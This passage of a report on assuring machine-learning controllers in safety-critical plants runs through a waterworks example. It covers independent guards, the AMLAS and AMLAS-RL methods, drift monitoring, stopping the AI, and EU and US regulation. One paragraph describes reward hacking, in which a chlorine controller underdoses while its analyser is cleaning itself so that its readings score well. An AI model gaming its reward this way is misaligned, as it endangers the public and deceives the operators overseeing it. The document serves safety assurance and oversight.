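| Controller | It misdoses no more than once a year | A year of silent running with no dangerous dose | A clean year rules out only rates above about three a year |
| Operators | They miss one alarm in ten | They caught 28 of 30 planted faults | The true miss rate could be nearly 20 per cent |

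If the last two doubts both proved justified, unacceptable water would get through about once in 170 years, three times the permitted frequency. The owner could reduce this to about once in 830 years by installing a trip that fails only once in 500 demands. Showing that the trip is that reliable would take about 1,500 trials without a failure.

### Why the case relies on guards

Bloomfield and Rushby explain this choice with the example of aircraft. A critical aircraft system may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, a rate far too low for testing alone to demonstrate. Manufacturers can justify claiming such a low rate only because they understand the design. They show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the software meets the specification, and that any software the specification does not require does no harm. Testing then adds to the confidence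 engineers have gained from this work.

An engineer could do the same for a conventional dosing program but not for a trained neural network, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby rely on simpler guards. Other researchers try to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches, particularly where a guard also needs AI to perceive its surroundings, as it does in a car but not when it reads a chlorine analyser.

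Guards still have to work together. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious failures come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified. For example, a program that saves electricity by pumping less might let the reservoir fall to one hour's supply. If the chlorine trip then correctly shut the outlet, the town could run out of water.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Even with good guards, the owner needs evidence about the model. If the chlorine controller misdosed every week, unacceptable water would still get past the guards about once in 19 years. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) first published AMLAS, the University of York's method for collecting such evidence, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes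 its six stages. Each stage has an argument template that developers fill in with their own evidence, and after a failure they may have to return to an earlier stage.

The first stage defines the scope: what the model must do for the whole system to be safe. For the waterworks, this means no more than one dangerous misdose a year. The second stage turns this into a requirement that developers can test. If the controller makes a prediction every five minutes, at most one in about 105,000 may be wrong by more than 0.4 mg/L. The developers must also state the conditions in which the requirement must hold, such as muddy water and noisy sensors.

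The third stage covers the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Paterson and colleagues illustrate relevance with a road-sign detector for British cars whose training images came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that Britain doesn't use. AMLAS requires three sets of data, one for building the model, one for comparing candidate versions and one for verification. People independent of the developers must collect and manage the verification set.

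In the fourth stage, the developers train the model and record the reasons for their choices. In the fifth, testers verify the model on data that deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. For the road-sign detector, they add fog until the model no longer meets its requirement, then check whether real fog could be that thick. The waterworks could do the same with turbidity.

The last stage is deployment. The on-site computer may run a compressed version of the model that is slightly less accurate, so engineers have to repeat tests on the actual equipment. They also list the assumptions that must remain true while the system is in use.

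Paterson and colleagues describe published applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but none in process plants. The method is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to choose precise safety metrics and justify the data. AMLAS can help a team show that errors stay below 0.4 mg/L, but chemists and health experts have to decide whether that is the right limit.

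### What changes for reinforcement learning

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed list of correct answers, and its actions affect which situations arise next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such controllers. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they build the system.

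AMLAS-RL also requires a record of the reward function, the formula that scores the controller's behaviour during training. A controller can earn a high score by doing something its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a chlorine controller rewarded for good analyser readings and low chlorine use might learn to underdose whenever the analyser is cleaning itself. Each low dose might seem reasonable on its own, so engineers need logs of whole sequences to notice the pattern.

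Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2 per cent of the time, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in 7.6 per cent of missions.

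The verification team got similar results in 500 random trials, then ran 250 more in which the vehicle started near the obstacle. In those 250, the success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage, and the vehicle never reached deployment.

Even the developers' results were less convincing than they seemed. Chance alone can move a success rate measured over 1,000 trials by about 3 percentage points, so a result of 60.2 per cent doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. The 20-step limit was also meant to apply to every mission, but both teams checked the average, which could meet the limit even if many stays were longer. Imrie and colleagues describe their simulator as a perfect match for the vehicle's environment, but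 no waterworks could expect such a match. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

### Confirmation bias and written challenges

The verification team found the weakness because it looked for one. Critics say that safety cases encourage teams to look for evidence of safety instead. For example, a team that has to show that a chlorine trip works may test it with a clean analyser rather than cover the probe in slime to try to make the trip fail. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that the risk is credible.

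The best-known safety case failure involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the review to warn of a paperwork culture, in which staff write elaborate arguments but do little to make the system safe. Hawkins draws a more favourable lesson from the review's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. Both can be right, because the effect of a safety case depends on how well it is prepared.

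Hawkins proposes that developers write down challenges to their own safety argument at every step, while they can still change the design. They can respond to a challenge by disproving it, changing the system or the argument, providing more reason for confidence, giving staff a new duty, or monitoring for signs that the challenge is true. They record each challenge and its answer. People who did not help write the safety case then review it.

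His example is an insulin pump whose list of hazards included low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge, based on experience with earlier pumps, is that the list omits allergic reactions. A similar challenge to the chlorine case might be that it omits the harmful by-products formed when chlorine reacts with organic matter. The controller could keep the residual on target by adding a lot of chlorine to water rich in organic matter, and neither analyser would detect the by-products. The works would need to add this hazard to its case and test for the by-products in a laboratory.

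Hawkins illustrates the method only on this simple example and leaves its validation to later work. Developers will also find it hard to think of challenges that contradict their own assumptions. Independent reviewers are therefore essential, and they should be free to run new tests as well as read the document.

### Retraining and other changes

Approving one version of an AI system is of little use if nobody can tell which version is running. Adelard wants version control to cover the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. Even the order of the training data can significantly change the result of training.

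Suppose the waterworks retrains its model with another year of data. The average error falls from 0.10 to 0.08 mg/L, but in cold, muddy water the largest error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 mg/L, above the limit of 0.4. Engineers who repeated only the tests for the conditions they had tried to improve would miss this. Because nobody can predict the side effects of retraining, Adelard expects any change to the data, algorithm or training process to require complete revalidation of the model.

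The trip's 300 trials would remain valid if the trip itself had not changed, which is another advantage of separate guards. The owner would still have to re-estimate how often the new model would trigger the trip.

Changes outside the model can matter as much as changes to it. A new turbidity sensor or a dam upstream could make the old training and test data unsuitable. Adelard advises owners to consider the cost of keeping the safety case up to date before they build the system, because upkeep may be feasible only where changes are rare.

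### Drift and withdrawal

Distribution shift can also build up slowly, as sensors age and rivers change. According to Adelard, training a model on a narrow range of conditions may make it more accurate at first but more vulnerable to drift.

A model may drift without showing an obvious fault. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that a model's accuracy can decline while the computer's processor and memory use stay normal. To detect drift, the waterworks could compare each predicted demand with the actual demand, calculated from the dose and the measured residual. If the daily average error normally varies by about 0.05 mg/L around zero, the 30-day average should stay within about 0.02 mg/L of zero. An average of 0.03 mg/L would be a clear warning, long before errors reached 0.4 mg/L. A drifting chlorine analyser would produce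 the same warning, so the works also needs laboratory samples to tell whether the model or the analyser has drifted.

Paterson and colleagues call this kind of continuous check online monitoring. They also recommend offline monitoring, which checks whether the safety requirements themselves are still right. One hospital AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. The developers had not identified this hazard during design.

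Someone also has to act on the warnings. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that few had evaluated such mechanisms in realistic operation. Existing tools rarely linked a warning to the model's records and to a person responsible for responding. A safety case can make that link by setting out the response in advance, as in this example for the waterworks.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
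| River water leaves the operating envelope | The conventional controller takes over immediately |
| The 30-day average error passes 0.03 mg/L | An engineer investigates within a week |
| The trip acts twice in a year | The manager withdraws the AI until engineers find the cause |
| Staff discover a hazard missing from the case | The manager restricts or stops the AI during a review |

Withdrawing the AI must also cancel anything it has already scheduled, as the title of Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) states. If the controller had queued dose changes for the next six hours, switching off only the model might not stop them.

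### Models that keep learning in service

A model that keeps learning could adapt to slow changes in a river without waiting for engineers to retrain it. Adelard recognises this benefit but thinks justifying such systems is unlikely to be feasible, and would limit them to uses where the plant can tolerate anything they might do.

A safer alternative is to collect new data in service, train a separate copy of the model on it and approve that copy as a new version. This is slow. If each version needed a year of silent running to cover all four seasons, the works could replace its model only once a year. Replaying recorded floods and cold spells could shorten the wait, though the usual limits of tests on recorded data would apply.

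### Incident records

Owners could write better safety cases if they knew how AI had failed at other plants. Ordinary industrial accidents often leave detailed public accounts. For example, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarises a US Chemical Safety Board report on a non-AI incident, the June 2025 explosion at Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Valves opened inadvertently, and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace and exploded, causing $95 million of damage. Operators of similar furnaces could read what had gone wrong within 16 months of the explosion.

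Public accounts of AI causing harm in industrial control are hard to find. Such incidents may be rare, companies may keep them private, or investigators may not recognise the AI's part in them. An investigator who finds that a valve opened by mistake needs to know whether an operator, a conventional program or a learned controller sent the command, and which version of the model was running. Many near misses never become public because a trip or an operator prevents the harm.

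Nobody can calculate an accident rate for learned controllers, because it is unclear how many are in use and for how many hours. Even 200 plant-years with no reported accidents would rule out only rates above about one per 67 plant-years, and only if any accident would have been reported.

Aviation shows what better reporting could achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines promptly report incidents as well as accidents, and how investigators examine them dispassionately. They cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Learned models may benefit less, because they are harder to repair. But a report that a chlorine controller had underdosed during an algal bloom would still help other waterworks, which could add blooms to their tests or switch to conventional control when one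 began.

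## What the law requires before deployment

A company can write a safety case voluntarily. Whether the law requires it to prove anything about its AI before deployment depends on the country, the industry and sometimes the amount of hazardous chemicals, such as chlorine, on the site. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In 2026, before those duties had begun to apply, the EU changed both the classification and the starting dates.

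The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. The EU published it in its legal gazette, the Official Journal, on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

An industrial AI system can be high-risk because of where a company uses it or because of the product that contains it. Either way, the classification usually depends on whether the AI is a "safety component".

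Annex III to the AI Act lists sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running roads and critical digital infrastructure, or "in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity" (European Union, 2024). The duties for these stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned.

The other route applies to products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. These duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

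Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the infrastructure entry applies only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate law on resilience. The entry therefore does not cover the same software when an operator without that status uses it, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Operators need not tell suppliers whether they have been designated, but they can require compliance in the purchase contract.

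The Commission reads "supply of water" to include sewage treatment. It leaves out oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of power stations. Chemical plants are not on the list either, so the reactor in the earlier example would not count as critical infrastructure, although its AI might still be high-risk under the law on pressure equipment.

These guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission's.

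### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property. A component now fulfils a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property.

A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI that companies use solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance, automating work or assisting users. The next paragraph removes this exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

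The narrowing is limited because the malfunction test in the 2024 text is unchanged. A provider (the company that develops the AI or has it developed) can now cite the system's stated purpose to show that the system has no safety function, but it still has to consider what happens when the system fails.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates the malfunction test with household gas appliances. An AI that tunes the flame to save energy does not serve a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion. An AI that only schedules heating around the family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst a fault could cause is a cold house or a high bill.

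The definition in the new text covers danger to property, but the paragraph that brings optimisers back into scope mentions only health and safety. It is unclear whether that paragraph covers an optimiser that could wreck an unattended compressor without hurting anyone.

A larger problem is that the Commission's May draft on infrastructure predates the amendment, and its only test is whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure. The draft excludes systems meant for optimisation and does not discuss those whose failure could hurt people. The amended Article 6 applies to the whole Act, so the final guidelines should include the malfunction test.

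Some of the draft's examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in electricity grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it passes anomalies to an operator for checking, even though the same program could do both.

Under the draft, companies should consider whether a separate backup could prevent the harm. For example, a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is outside the high-risk class partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. This gives owners a reason to install separate trips and relief valves. But the company is the first to judge whether the backup is independent.

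### The duties

Most of the duties fall on the provider. A waterworks that builds its own controller and puts it into service is both a provider and a deployer (the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system).

The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must repeat this work throughout the system's life. The Act does not set an acceptable failure probability, so the provider needs something like the layer of protection calculation to choose one.

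Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where the system will be used. A pressure model trained on the pipes of a flat city would need more data before it could be used in a hilly town.

The provider must keep technical documentation for ten years, and the system must record events automatically. These logs must be kept for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for harm that takes years to appear.

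The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. It must also withstand errors, faults and cyberattacks, and a model that keeps learning must not reinforce its own mistakes through feedback.

Article 14, which the 2026 law left unchanged, deals with human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can supervise it effectively while it runs. Supervisors must be able to:

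- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

At a sewage works, stopping the AI in a safe state should mean handing over to conventional control. Deployers must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. With that authority, operators should not need to phone for permission to switch the AI off, as some did at Yokkaichi.

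Article 14 does not specify how many errors supervisors must catch. A provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual, but many of the students whom Manzey and colleagues warned still followed the wrong diagnosis. Testing whether supervisors catch planted errors would give much better evidence that oversight works.

After deployment, providers must monitor the system and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers must also register infrastructure systems nationally. Authorities could start to fill the gap in public records of industrial AI by publishing summaries of these incident reports and registrations.

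### When a provider may assess itself

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

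For AI in a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in the product law and adds the AI Act's requirements. Under the law on pressure equipment, a notified body must examine a large steam boiler, so it would also examine an AI that served as one of the boiler's safety components.

Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards with official legal status. A manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements, so the option is unavailable until those exist.

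Oddly, an outside body would have to examine the AI that protects one factory's boiler, but not the AI that protects a town's water supply. The self-assessment for the water system could still be good, and authorities can inspect it later, but the law doesn't require anyone independent to look for weaknesses before the system starts operating, the way the verification team did in the AMLAS-RL study.

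A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a model that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The law therefore allows continuous learning within those planned changes, but Adelard thinks developers would rarely be able to justify it on safety grounds.

### Machinery

The amendment largely removes machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act. The European Union says this is to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In a process plant, machinery includes compressors and mixers.

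The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for AI, which apply from 20 January 2027. They set specific requirements for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. One example might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes too close. The manufacturer cannot certify such a component alone, even by following harmonised standards, and must use a notified body.

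The risk assessment must cover how a self-evolving control system's behaviour is meant to change after sale. The system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The system must also record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer or user must keep that data for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years.

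The rules are less clear about a model that stops learning before sale. Read literally, "self-evolving" excludes such a model, so its manufacturer might not need a notified body. But a fixed model that processes camera images can also fail to detect a person, and its mistakes are just as hard to trace.

### Three systems under the EU rules

An AI that optimises a chemical plant's energy use is not high-risk if it only moves jobs that use a lot of electricity to cheaper hours and the plant is safe under any schedule it picks. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts this kind of optimiser with an AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

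If the optimiser instead adjusts the fuel and air in a steam boiler, and a bad setting could cause an explosion, it would probably be a safety component of pressure equipment. A furnace that is not pressure equipment would be harder to classify. The EU's gas appliance law excludes appliances designed for industrial processes, so the Commission's household example does not directly apply. The furnace would more likely come under machinery law.

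The second system controls the pressure in a town's drinking-water pipes. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can let dirty water seep in through cracks. The European Commission lists an AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system as high-risk, but its examples do not include a pressure controller.

*Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure does not need to function. A water company could argue in court that its controller runs the pumps and is therefore an ordinary part of the supply, not a safety component. The argument seems weak, because a recital cannot override Article 6, under which a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health. If the company is a designated critical entity, the controller is probably high-risk, although an independent relief valve and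 low-pressure cut-off would help the company argue otherwise.

The third system proposes how far the beams of a new hall may sit from their planned positions. An error could bring down the roof, but the system is almost certainly not high-risk legally. Building design is not in Annex III, the EU's construction products law is not among the listed product laws, and the software is not a component of the finished hall.

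Under the draft guidelines, an AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges is high-risk if a designated road operator uses it. The Act can therefore cover software that monitors a bridge for overloading, but not software used to help work out how much the bridge could carry. A model that estimates a river's low flow for a discharge permit also appears to fall outside the high-risk class.

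| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy optimiser that only reschedules jobs | No | Failure wastes money |
| Energy optimiser that controls a large steam boiler's flame | Probably, from August 2028 | Failure could cause an explosion |
| Water-pressure controller at a designated operator | Probably, from December 2027 | Failure could contaminate water |
| The same controller at another operator | No, on the Commission's reading | The operator lacks critical status |
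| Software that proposes structural tolerances | No | Neither list covers it |

### The United States

US rules on chemical accidents apply to a site because of the chemicals it holds, whatever software runs it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies its process safety management rule to sites with more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets its own thresholds in its risk management rule, which also protects people who live or work nearby.

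OSHA's threshold for chlorine gas is 1,500 pounds, and the EPA's is 2,500. A single one-ton cylinder at a waterworks exceeds OSHA's threshold, and two exceed both. Federal OSHA does not cover state and local government employees, so a city-run waterworks may be regulated only by the EPA and a state agency.

Both rules apply whether or not the site uses AI. Before changing the technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process, the owner must consider the change's effect on safety, record its technical basis, update the procedures and train the workers. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt. Owners must also repeat their hazard analysis at least every five years and investigate near misses that could have been catastrophic.

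Connecting a learned controller to a covered reactor would clearly be a change. Retraining the controller should also count as a change, but a plant might skip the review if it treats the new version as a routine software update.

These rules cover some of what the AI Act misses. An energy optimiser that adjusts a covered process needs a review whatever its purpose, so nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component. But the rules have no specific requirements for training data or drift, and a reviewer who does not know to ask about them may approve a poor model. The rules also would not normally cover the pressure in a town's water mains or the tolerances of a hall, which fall under drinking-water rules, building codes and the responsibilities of licensed engineers.

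The EU's Seveso III Directive is a similar law for chemical sites. It requires operators that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to prevent major accidents, whether or not they use AI. A plant therefore still has legal duties if its AI could cause such an accident, even when that AI is not high-risk under the AI Act.

### Nuclear sites and China

Nuclear regulators in the UK, the US and Canada also regulate AI mainly through existing law. A British site operator must justify a safety-related modification in its safety case. In the US, a plant owner may make a change without the regulator's prior approval only if the change meets a set of criteria, including that it does not raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. Canadian operators must stay within the conditions on which their licence is based.

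The three regulators set out shared principles for AI in a joint paper in 2024. They would judge each use by how serious an AI failure would be and how independently the AI acts. This approach suits nuclear sites, which have few operators and close supervision. It would be hard to apply to thousands of waterworks, because someone has to review each case in detail.

China has no single equivalent of the AI Act. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they would normally not cover a model that a factory uses only internally. The factory must still obey general work safety law. Testing methods for industrial AI are under discussion. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a conference in Beijing in early December 2026 included a forum on the reliability of industrial AI agents, but the forum created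 no legal duties.

### For and against the EU's changes

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that the amendment passed with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

The main argument for the delay is that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A water company required to achieve "appropriate" accuracy in August 2026 would have had to guess what that meant, and might have paid for tests that a later standard made useless. Existing safety laws also continued to apply in the meantime.

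The strongest objection to the 16-month delay is that it permanently exempts more systems from the high-risk duties. The duties will not apply to a system placed on the market or put into service before the deadline unless its design later changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit by then may go on selling identical ones. A private water company could install a pressure controller in November 2027 and run it for decades without ever having to meet the duties.

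Retraining makes this worse. If it counts as a significant design change, companies have a reason not to retrain a drifting model. If it does not, a model could behave quite differently from the one first installed and still be exempt.

Supporters of the new definition can point out that the old one gave companies little help in deciding whether a convenience feature was a safety component. Treating every such feature as high-risk would use up inspectors' time and discourage useful products. Critics can answer that the provider decides what a system is for and has a financial reason to call it an efficiency tool. The malfunction test limits that danger if the Commission also applies it to infrastructure.

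The exemption for existing systems is harder to defend than either the delay or the definition. The law already requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they entered service. Applying the same deadline to private operators would have given companies time to prepare without exempting their older systems indefinitely.
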